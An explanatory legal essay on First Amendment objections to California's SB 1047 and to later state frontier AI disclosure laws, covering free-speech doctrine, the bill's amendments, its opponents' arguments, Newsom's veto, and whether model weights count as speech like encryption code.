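# First Amendment objections to California's SB 1047 and later state frontier AI laws

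## The free-speech rules and the bills they were used against

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to guard against mass-casualty or very costly harm. Some opponents argued that training a model, releasing it and answering questions with it are all speech, and that the First Amendment does not let a state restrict speech in that way. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court ruled on the argument.

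California has since passed SB 53, New York the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), and Illinois SB 315, all covering the same class of models. These laws rely mainly on disclosure, requiring companies to publish documents on how they handle severe risks, so they involve a different part of free-speech law, the right not to speak. Before signing the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing something similar but had been unwilling, according to the *Daily Herald*.

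The leading Supreme Court cases behind both objections are mostly old, and none concerns AI. They involve draft-card burning, an electric company's advertising, a lawyer's fees and a notice posted in a pregnancy clinic.

### Frontier models and model weights

The state laws apply to frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois places the heavier duties on "large frontier developers", companies with gross revenue above $500 million a year.

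Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file. Once the file is published, anyone with enough hardware can run, copy or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Publishing weights resembles both publishing a text and shipping a machine, and free-speech law treats texts and machines very differently.

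### States and companies under the First Amendment

The First Amendment's text restrains only Congress, which "shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech. Since *Gitlow v. New York* in 1925, the Supreme Court has applied the same limit to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, as Valerie Brannon notes in a 2019 report for Congress, *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment*. A California statute therefore faces the same free-speech limits as a federal one.

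Companies can invoke those limits too. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and it kept the ban in place after the shortage had eased. One company sued. New York's highest court saw little value in advertising by a monopoly whose customers cannot choose another supplier, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and struck down the ban in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). On the same day, it held that utilities have full First Amendment protection when they comment directly on public issues. The level of protection therefore depends on the kind of speech, not on whether the speaker is a corporation.

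Commercial speech is the kind that gets less protection. Brannon reports that the Supreme Court first squarely protected it in 1976 and has since defined it in two slightly different ways: speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, and "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". An advertisement fits both definitions. A document in which an AI company describes how it tests for catastrophic failures fits the first badly, because it proposes no sale, and whether it fits the second is open to argument. Whether such a document counts as commercial speech determines whether a state has a realistic chance of defending its law.

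### Speech, conduct and content

A judge hearing a free-speech challenge first asks what the law regulates. If it regulates non-expressive conduct, the First Amendment has little bearing on it. If it regulates speech or expressive conduct, the judge asks whether the law singles out speech by its content. The answers determine which legal test applies, and the choice of test very often decides the case.

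The standard case on expressive conduct began on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse in March 1966, when David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration cards before a crowd. O'Brien told the jury that he wanted other people to reconsider their views on the war. A federal statute made it a crime to destroy the cards knowingly, and he argued that it punished symbolic speech. The justices upheld his conviction in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). They refused to accept that conduct becomes speech whenever a person means to express an idea by it. But they were willing to assume that the burning communicated something, and they set out when a government may regulate such conduct all the same:

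- the regulation lies within the government's constitutional power;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression;
- the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

The draft-card law met all four conditions. It covered private as well as public burning, and the cards had practical uses, such as proving registration and reminding men to report a change of address. If Congress had punished only people who burned cards in protest, the law would have failed the third condition, because Congress's interest would have been in the message.

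This is a form of intermediate scrutiny, and its modern wording is less strict than "no greater than is essential". In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults verify their age before they view sexual material online. It did so because the law advanced important interests unrelated to suppressing speech and did "not burden substantially more speech than necessary", as quoted in Hogan Lovells's *Supreme Court sets new standards for restricting online adult sexual content*. The Court also said that laws that target protected speech for what it communicates get strict scrutiny, while laws that burden protected speech only incidentally get intermediate scrutiny. Laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, get rational-basis review, under which a court checks little more than whether the law is a reasonable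 way to address the problem.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) finds that the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny, and sometimes something close to rational-basis review, to laws that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct and burden speech only incidentally.

A state cannot get the easier test by calling speech conduct. Colorado barred licensed counselors from practicing conversion therapy on minors and defended the ban as a rule about professional treatment. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged it. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her, with one justice dissenting. It held that a law that mostly regulates conduct still gets searching review if it regulates speech in the case at hand. Under the ruling, a law can get lighter review as an incidental burden on speech only if it restricts speech integrally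 related to separately unlawful conduct, or restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to content. Colorado's law did neither, since it let a counselor support a client's gender transition but forbade her to help a client who wanted to change in the other direction.

A state that regulates how a company trains or secures an AI model would naturally rely on *O'Brien*, and a developer would cite *Chiles*. Neither case fits perfectly. Chiles's conduct consisted only of speech, and Colorado had restricted which views she could express. Training a model involves power, chips and buildings as well as text, and a rule that the model be secured against theft doesn't restrict which views it can express.

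### Strict scrutiny and the commercial exception

Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), as Brannon summarizes it, a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of the topic or idea expressed, if the state cannot justify it without referring to the speech's content, or if the legislature adopted it because it disagreed with the message. A law that forbade AI systems to discuss a particular subject would clearly be content-based. A law that applies to every model above a computing threshold is harder to classify, because the threshold does not depend on subject matter, but the harms the law aims to prevent may come about through what a model tells its users.

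Strict scrutiny then applies, which means the law is presumed unconstitutional unless the government proves that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. Few laws survive this test. Brannon quotes a 2018 count by Robert McNamara and Paul Sherman, who found that the Supreme Court had upheld a speech restriction under it only twice in the country's history. A few long-established categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and "fighting words", fall outside the usual rule, and the Court has been reluctant to add to them.

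Commercial speech is the exception that matters most for companies. The U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons in *Central Hudson* for letting governments regulate its content. Sellers know their products and markets well, so they can judge whether what they say is accurate. And the profit motive makes commercial speech hardy, less likely than other speech to wither under a rule that reaches too far. The *Central Hudson* test has four parts:

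1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the government may ban it.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The regulation must directly advance that interest. "Ineffective or remote support" is too little.
4. The regulation must not be more extensive than is necessary to serve the interest.

New York's advertising ban passed the first three parts of the test. Nobody claimed that the advertisements were false, energy conservation was a substantial interest, and less advertising would mean less demand. The ban failed the fourth part because it also covered advertising for electrical equipment that would not have raised total energy use.

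### Prior restraint and compelled speech

A prior restraint stops speech before anyone can hear it, whereas most speech laws punish the speaker afterward. It can be a court order against publication or a rule that the speaker must first get permission. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to later punishment. In the best-known example, from 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a secret government history of the Vietnam War. An AI safety law may raise the same issue by forbidding a company to release a model until it has met certain conditions. If releasing a model is speech, that rule resembles a licensing system for publishers, but if it is conduct, the rule resembles the approval a new drug needs before it goes on sale, which is not generally considered censorship.

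The First Amendment also restricts compelled speech, because it protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. The Supreme Court established this in cases about schoolchildren made to salute the flag (*West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, 1943) and drivers made to display a state motto on their license plates (*Wooley v. Maynard*, 1977). A disclosure mandate dictates what someone says, so courts generally treat it as content-based and, outside commercial contexts, ordinarily apply strict scrutiny. Applied without exception, the principle would threaten requirements for ingredient lists, securities filings and drug warnings.

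The U.S. Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* concerned a lawyer's newspaper advertisement. Philip Zauderer offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they recovered nothing. He did not mention that a losing client might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Court upheld that part of the discipline. It noted that the state had required Zauderer to add a fact without stopping him from telling the public anything. Since the law protects commercial speech mainly for the information it gives consumers, the Court reasoned, an advertiser's interest in withholding a particular fact is "minimal".

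Under the *Zauderer* test, a required commercial disclosure is valid if it consists of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which the service is available, is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. A footnote helps states a great deal by adding that a disclosure rule does not fail merely because the state could have reached its goal by other means or because the rule addresses only part of a problem. Ohio also did not need a survey to show that the advertisement misled people. The Court found the risk of deception self-evident because most laypeople do not know that "fees" and "costs" are different.

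Lower courts disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI describe the competing views in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). On the broad view, *Zauderer* governs required commercial disclosures and *Central Hudson* governs restrictions on commercial speech, whatever legitimate interest the state pursues. Other courts treat *Zauderer* as a narrow exception, so disclosure requirements that do not qualify for it must pass *Central Hudson*. Some judges would confine *Zauderer* to laws that correct misleading advertising, the only setting in which the Supreme Court has used it to uphold a disclosure requirement. This is still a minority position, but it would be a serious problem for AI disclosure laws, whose main purpose is to inform the public about risk.

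### How NIFLA changed the word "uncontroversial"

For three decades, courts applying the phrase "purely factual and uncontroversial" gave little weight to "uncontroversial" and looked only at whether the required statement was true, as Stenz (2019) recounts in *The Demise of Zauderer*. Their approach changed after a challenge to a California law on pregnancy centers.

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*, concerned a California law on centers that mostly exist to persuade women not to have abortions. Licensed clinics had to post or hand out a notice that California offers free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, with a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to state, on site and in every advertisement, that they had no medical license and no licensed provider. The centers asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have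 suspended the law while the case proceeded, and lost in the lower courts. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them, 5–4.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, gave two reasons why *Zauderer* did not cover the licensed notice. The notice advertised the state's services rather than describing the clinic's own, and its subject included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The second reason has caused the trouble, because it made a true notice controversial even though nobody disputed that California ran those programs. If that reason is enough by itself, a company can concede that a required statement is accurate and still argue that its subject is too contested for the lenient test. If it depends on the first reason, *NIFLA* is a narrower case about making one party advertise for another. Thomas did not say which reading was correct, so lower courts have had to decide.

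The licensed notice also failed intermediate scrutiny. California wanted to tell low-income women about its programs, but it had exempted most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, which serve the same women. It could also have run its own information campaign or put up signs on public property near the centers. California claimed that an earlier campaign had drawn a weak response, but that would not prove that such campaigns could not work.

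The unlicensed notice failed even assuming *Zauderer* applied. The state had to show a real harm, and it had no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics. The rules were also burdensome. They required 48-point type at the entrance, fixed wording whatever the center itself said, and versions in as many as 13 languages in some counties. The majority also objected that the law singled out a "curiously narrow subset of speakers". That objection is hard to reconcile with the 1985 footnote, which let states attack a problem one piece at a time. Laws that apply only to AI companies above a revenue threshold also single out speakers, although a line based on size is easier to explain than one drawn around opponents of abortion.

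States defending disclosure laws now cite a limit in *NIFLA* when they can. The majority said it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. It did not say how old a type of warning must be to count as long considered permissible, and all warnings about AI are recent.

### One label under three tests

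Suppose a state requires every bottle of a household cleaner to carry the words "Contains compound X". The statement is true, it describes the product, and nobody disputes it.

Under *Zauderer*, the label would very probably be upheld, at least in a court that accepts informing buyers as a sufficient purpose. The state needs a reasonable connection between the label and its aim. A manufacturer's argument that the state could list such products on a website instead would fail, because other available means do not matter under this test.

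Under *Central Hudson*, the manufacturer would have arguments against the same three words. Public health is a substantial interest, but the label may not directly advance it if hardly any shoppers know what compound X is. And if the compound is dangerous only when inhaled, labeling only spray bottles might work as well. The result would depend on the evidence.

The label would probably fail strict scrutiny. Because the state can publish the information itself on the website, it would struggle to show that it had to compel a manufacturer to provide it.

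If the required label instead said "Compound X may cause lung disease" while studies conflicted, the sentence might well be defensible, but a court could decide that the scientific dispute makes it controversial. The state would then lose the lenient *Zauderer* test before it could make its case. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have applied *Zauderer* to warnings about cigarettes and sugar and to country-of-origin labels on meat, but that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has refused to apply it to cancer warnings for two chemicals whose risks scientists dispute. They suspect that judges are more skeptical of disclosures that make a company criticize its own product than of those that tell users how the product works, although no formal rule makes this distinction.

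### Chronology

Illinois was the last of the three states to act, and its law goes further in one respect. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law and New York's amended RAISE Act both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

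- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- **September 2024:** Newsom signs AB 2013, which makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier AI disclosure law.
- **December 11, 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order directed against state AI laws.
- **December 19, 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
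- **March 27, 2026:** New York amends the RAISE Act, bringing it closer to SB 53.
- **July 6, 2026:** Governor Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315.

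## SB 1047 and the people who called it a speech restriction

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 that spring. The Assembly passed a heavily amended version on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day. By then, some of the best-known objections were to wording no longer in the bill.

### What the final bill required

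The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor regulated developers of frontier models it called "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify.

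Most of the duties depended on the definition of critical harm. A model had to cause or "materially enable" one of these:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it;
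- losses on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill came closest to openly regulating speech in its phrase about instructions, since a chatbot gives instructions by answering a question. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources.

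Under the bill, before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer then had to publish the protocol, and could redact it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full version. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

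People who objected on speech grounds cared most about a separate rule. It barred developers from releasing a model to the public, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The rule applied equally to companies that sold access to a model and companies that published the weights. It was looser than a licensing system because developers judged the risk themselves and did not need state approval for a release, but the attorney general could dispute their judgment in court.

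Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. It would also have to send the attorney general a signed compliance statement each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that barely met the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could seek them only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

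### What changed between May and August

The California Legislature's June 5 text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the wording of the Senate's May version, which differed from the final bill on almost every point that bears on speech.

| Provision | Senate version, May 2024 | Enrolled bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
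| Safety certification | Exemption for developers who certify, under penalty of perjury, that they can rule out hazardous capabilities | No exemption; yearly compliance statement with no perjury clause |
| Safety protocol | Copy to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division | Redacted copy to the public and the attorney general |
| Official guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it |
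| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives of the model | Only models the developer controls |
| Training | Developer must refrain if an unreasonable risk remains | No such rule |
| Release | Developer must "refrain" if an unreasonable risk remains | Developer "shall not" release |
| Audits | By third parties "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year, with a published report |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
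| Civil penalties | No such condition | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

Several of these changes made the bill easier to defend against a speech challenge, although the legislature had other reasons for them. The final text dropped the duty to refrain from training, which was the bill's most severe restriction if training a model is speech. It also dropped the threat of perjury charges. The May version required a developer that wanted the exemption to swear, before training a model, to what the model could do. The Assembly committee called this confusing because the developer would be assessing a model "before it exists", and proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee's objection was about workability, but a criminal penalty attached to a required prediction was also an obvious target for a compelled-speech challenge.

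The shutdown amendment probably helped most. A developer that publishes its weights can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so the original definition made publication legally risky even if the model was harmless. The blog post *SB 1047*, part of a series on AI accountability, called that wording incompatible with open models. The committee's amendments required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives it controlled. To reassure open-source developers, the committee told them that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The change also removed something close to an indirect ban on publishing weights.

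The effect of the change on public information is less clear. In May, the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the resulting harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The committee thought this excluded too many harms. If a robot went on a stabbing spree, its maker could argue that the attacker might just as easily have used a knife. The committee proposed a narrower exclusion, for harm from information that is otherwise publicly accessible. But it worried that this would give advanced AI some of the protection websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. Wiener agreed to keep working on the language. The final exclusion protected developers in fewer situations than the May wording, but it expressly covered models that repeat publicly accessible information, which is the case a speech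 challenger would most like to bring.

It also helped that the final bill only required developers to take official guidance into account. A state office that could bind developers with guidance on hazardous capabilities might in time have used that power to influence models' answers to users.

Other amendments made a speech challenge more likely to succeed. The committee noticed that "refrain" might mean only that a developer should try not to release a dangerous model, and replaced the word with an outright prohibition. It also proposed requiring developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. That would have looked much more like a licensing system, with a private auditor as the licensor. The final bill kept the audits but did not make them a condition of release.

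The amendments also made the bill compel more public speech. The May version required a developer to give its protocol to the state, while the August version required it to publish both the protocol and the audit report. The amendments did remove one earlier publication duty, a requirement to publish a uniform price schedule for access to a model.

The amendments made SB 1047 milder in general, but their change to the attorney general's powers left it more exposed to a prior restraint claim. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a defense of the bill, treats the narrowing of the attorney general's power to sue as the most significant amendment. In the enrolled text, however, the requirement of harm or an imminent threat applies to civil penalties but not to injunctions. The reverse was true in earlier versions. A company that regards a model release as publication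 would worry more about an order that stops the release than about a fine afterward.

### Who made the speech argument

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the argument most directly in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It argued that the Supreme Court has consistently treated electronic communications, "including programming language", as protected speech, and cited *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). It called the bill "a form of unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", meaning code, and predicted a First Amendment lawsuit if the bill passed. The two cases support the argument less directly than the group implied, because neither decided whether code is speech. *Reno* struck down federal limits on indecent material online, and *Brown* struck down a California ban on selling violent video games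 to minors.

The group also quoted Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who had called the bill "probably illegal". The passage it quoted is about laws that are too broad for the problem they address, and doesn't mention speech.

The group's page puts the constitutional argument last, after complaints that the bill discriminates against startups, that its requirements are vague, and that the threat of perjury charges would drive developers out of California. The perjury complaint was accurate when the clause was in the bill, but it did not apply to the version that passed. One of the page's examples does involve expression. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center imagined a hacker with poor English who asks a model to write a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords at a wastewater plant. The model contributes only an ordinary business email. Ball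 used the example to show that developers might face criminal investigation for harm they couldn't foresee. He did not present it as a free-speech problem, though it would serve as one.

The fullest version of the argument appeared in Techdirt's *SB 1047*, which Jess Miers, a visiting law professor at the University of Akron, wrote while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. She made three separate claims:

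- Limits on developing and releasing models could infringe a constitutional right to code. She cited *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case from the 1990s about export controls on encryption software.
- Generative AI services process and produce expression, so they deserve the editorial discretion that social media platforms have under the First Amendment.
- Mandatory reporting chills expression, because companies that expect regulators to examine every disclosure will disclose less. She credited this point to the law professor Eric Goldman.

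The third claim is the most relevant to the laws that followed because it is an objection to disclosure requirements rather than to restrictions on models. Miers applied it mainly to safety testing, arguing that developers might avoid looking for flaws if each discovery could create legal liability. This is a serious policy objection, but it is not enough on its own as a constitutional one, since almost any reporting duty gives a company some reason to avoid learning what it would have to report.

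Her article misdescribes the final bill in places. It uses the terms "positive safety determination" and "hazardous capabilities", which the legislature had removed by then. It also calls Google's BERT a covered model, although even the most advanced systems of 2024 fell well short of the threshold. Most of the article is about innovation, startups and international competition. Apart from the remark about reporting, its constitutional claims take up two paragraphs near the end. Miers was also not wholly independent of the trade group Chamber of Progress, which cited her earlier analysis of the bill and identified her as its legal counsel.

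Chamber of Progress also listed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as an opponent of the bill but did not give the firm's reasons, so the listing is not evidence that a16z objected on free-speech grounds.

Civil-liberties organizations are hard to find in the record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, lists nine opponents, all business and industry groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the American Civil Liberties Union are not among them. Chamber of Progress's later, longer list includes think tanks and individual researchers but none of these three organizations, though a trade group making a First Amendment argument would have had good reason to mention such allies. The lists don't show what the three organizations wrote elsewhere, but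 they make it unlikely that the three were prominent members of the coalition against the bill.

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, filed comments with a federal agency that was studying open models. CDT (2024) advised that the government might need to tailor any policy on such models to satisfy the First Amendment. The comments did not concern SB 1047, but they show that the worry about open weights and free speech was not limited to industry.

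### Open source and innovation

Open-source developers had the most at stake in the claim that publishing weights is speech, but their best-known objections were about the bill's consequences. They feared that developers would stop publishing models if they could be held liable for what strangers did with them.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a statement quoted by Reason magazine that the "natural response from developers" to SB 1047 would be to stop releasing open-source models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted that the bill would "shackle open-source development", make developers hesitant to write code and collaborate, and cripple academic research. Li was describing damage to a field of research, though a lawyer could recast it as a chilling effect on speech.

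Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, wrote in his letter *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that he was "alarmed" at what he called an attack on open source and AI innovation. Ben Brooks was then head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. His *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) argued that a bill aimed at the largest companies might unintentionally suppress open releases and hurt independent researchers and small businesses.

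The AI company Answer.AI made a more technical criticism that came closer to the speech question. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) separates release, which means making a model's weights and code available, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them. It criticizes the bill for using both terms without defining them. The distinction would be useful in a First Amendment case because release looks more like publishing and deployment looks more like operating a product. Answer.AI presented it as a way to write safety laws that don't harm open source. The final bill didn't include the distinction, and its prohibition covered both using a dangerous model and making one available.

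The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition, also raised practical objections. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Chamber complained that developers would be liable for downstream uses they couldn't control, and that they would have to vouch for a model's safety before they could train and test it. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already disputed the second point. At that stage, a developer only had to decide whether it could vouch for the model, and if it couldn't, it could still train the model under extra safeguards.

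These objections led to changes in the bill. The shutdown amendment addressed a complaint from open-source developers, and the final bill reserved a seat for their community on a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The $100 million cost threshold gave smaller developers some assurance that the bill would not apply to them. The Assembly committee's explanation of its amendments does not cite free speech as a reason for any of them.

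### How the bill's supporters replied

Most of the attacks on the bill were about policy, and Wiener and the bill's sponsors mostly defended it on those grounds. At a Senate hearing in the spring, he called it "a pro safety and pro innovation" bill, according to a CalMatters transcript. At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing, he accepted the proposed amendments, including the end of the exemption, according to a second CalMatters transcript. When the Assembly passed the bill, 49–15 by his office's count, he argued in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that "innovation and safety can go hand in hand". He answered the complaint about startups by saying that only a handful of developers would have any new duties.

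The comments in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis don't discuss the First Amendment, though the committee would have been the natural place for a constitutional debate. Chamber of Progress had made a different argument, that the bill made developers guard against "imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". The committee replied that the leaders of the main AI companies had themselves warned of a risk of extinction. It added that seven companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models before release and protect unreleased weights, so the bill required much of what the industry had already agreed to do. This is a good answer to the claim that the duties are unreasonable, but it would be less useful in a First Amendment case, because a company that volunteers to publish something can still object to an order to publish it.

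The Assembly committee came slightly closer to addressing the issue. It denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI" and described the release rule as a prohibition for extreme cases only. This partly answers the charge of prior restraint, though the committee was arguing that the bill wasn't onerous. The committee also somewhat understated how restrictive its own proposal was, because in the same analysis it recommended requiring developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

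Brookings answered the critics by pointing to tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under that law, so Brookings argued that the bill largely clarified an existing obligation. Brookings used this argument to reassure developers about the cost of compliance, but the argument also has some relevance to speech, because a general duty of care does not single out expression.

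The legal publication Lawfare ran an article that directly answered the constitutional argument. Its authors agreed that the First Amendment criticism was "quite weak" even though they disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, which makes their conclusion somewhat more credible. They identified two theories behind the criticism, one that publishing weights is like publishing code and one that rests on the outputs of models. They also wrote of critics who often cited *Bernstein* and the cases after it, which suggests that the speech argument had spread beyond Chamber of Progress and Miers.

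### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) doesn't mention the First Amendment, free speech, censorship or code. Its closest phrase is "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom", which Newsom credits in part for California's lead in AI.

His main objection was to regulating models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to a large system's most basic functions whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. And he worried that the bill might curtail innovation. The opponents' complaint about open source, prominent over the summer, doesn't appear in the message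 either.

In his veto message, Newsom was careful not to deny that California could regulate. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, insisted that "safety protocols must be adopted", and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He probably would not have written that if he thought the First Amendment barred this kind of law. He may still have worried that some parts of SB 1047 would lose in court, since he did not have to list every reason for the veto in his message.

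Reactions to the veto followed the same lines. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. In a statement, the California Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

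On this evidence, the speech argument had little influence on the outcome. The innovation argument appeared in the veto message and the open-source argument led to changes in the bill, but the speech argument did neither. The two opponents who developed it most clearly placed it after their economic objections. Its political weakness in 2024 is not evidence about its legal merit, because legislators and a governor can ignore a constitutional objection that a judge would have to decide. Chamber of Progress seems to have understood this, since it used the First Amendment mainly to warn that California would face an expensive lawsuit.

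## SB 1047 and the release of model weights: whether weights are speech

Opponents who said that SB 1047 would censor developers argued that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech, and that model weights are like source code because both are files that tell a computer what to do. They concluded that a rule keeping a developer from releasing weights is a prior restraint, because it stops speech before publication.

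The argument also appeared in early 2024 in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that was studying open models. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla led a joint comment warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), arguing that the cases on source code do not extend to weights.

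There are only a few of those cases. None of them concerned an AI model, and the most famous has no legal force.

### The encryption cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method he named Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in two programs written in C, and he later explained the programs' steps in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export license for all of this material. The department exempted the paper after he sued. The Commerce Department then took over licensing encryption software. Its rules treated posting source code online as an export unless the author kept foreigners from reaching it. They exempted source code printed on paper, but not the same code on a floppy disk.

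In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to exchange scientific ideas. It took no position on object code, the string of 0s and 1s that a computer runs. The majority found the export licensing system invalid because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. They could refuse any export that seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once an application reached the president, and no court could review their final decision.

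The Ninth Circuit's September 30 order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion less than five months after it was issued, because a majority of the court's judges had voted to rehear the case. The dispute became moot before the rehearing took place. Critics of SB 1047 invoked *Bernstein*, and lawyers can still cite the panel's reasoning, which other courts have found useful, but no court has to follow it.

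Even if the opinion were still binding, it would support only part of the objection. The panel condemned a license that officials could withhold for almost any reason, but SB 1047 required no state approval for a release. A court order blocking a release would be a prior restraint if weights are speech, but a judge would issue it under a standard written into the statute, and a higher court could review it.

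In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. Yet they classify restrictions on open release, or on paid access to a model on the developer's servers, as an administrative prior restraint. These conclusions are consistent only if the restraint falls on something other than the weights, such as the text a model would have produced.

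Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, challenged the same export rules. He wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed a license. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a license if it contained the controlled software.

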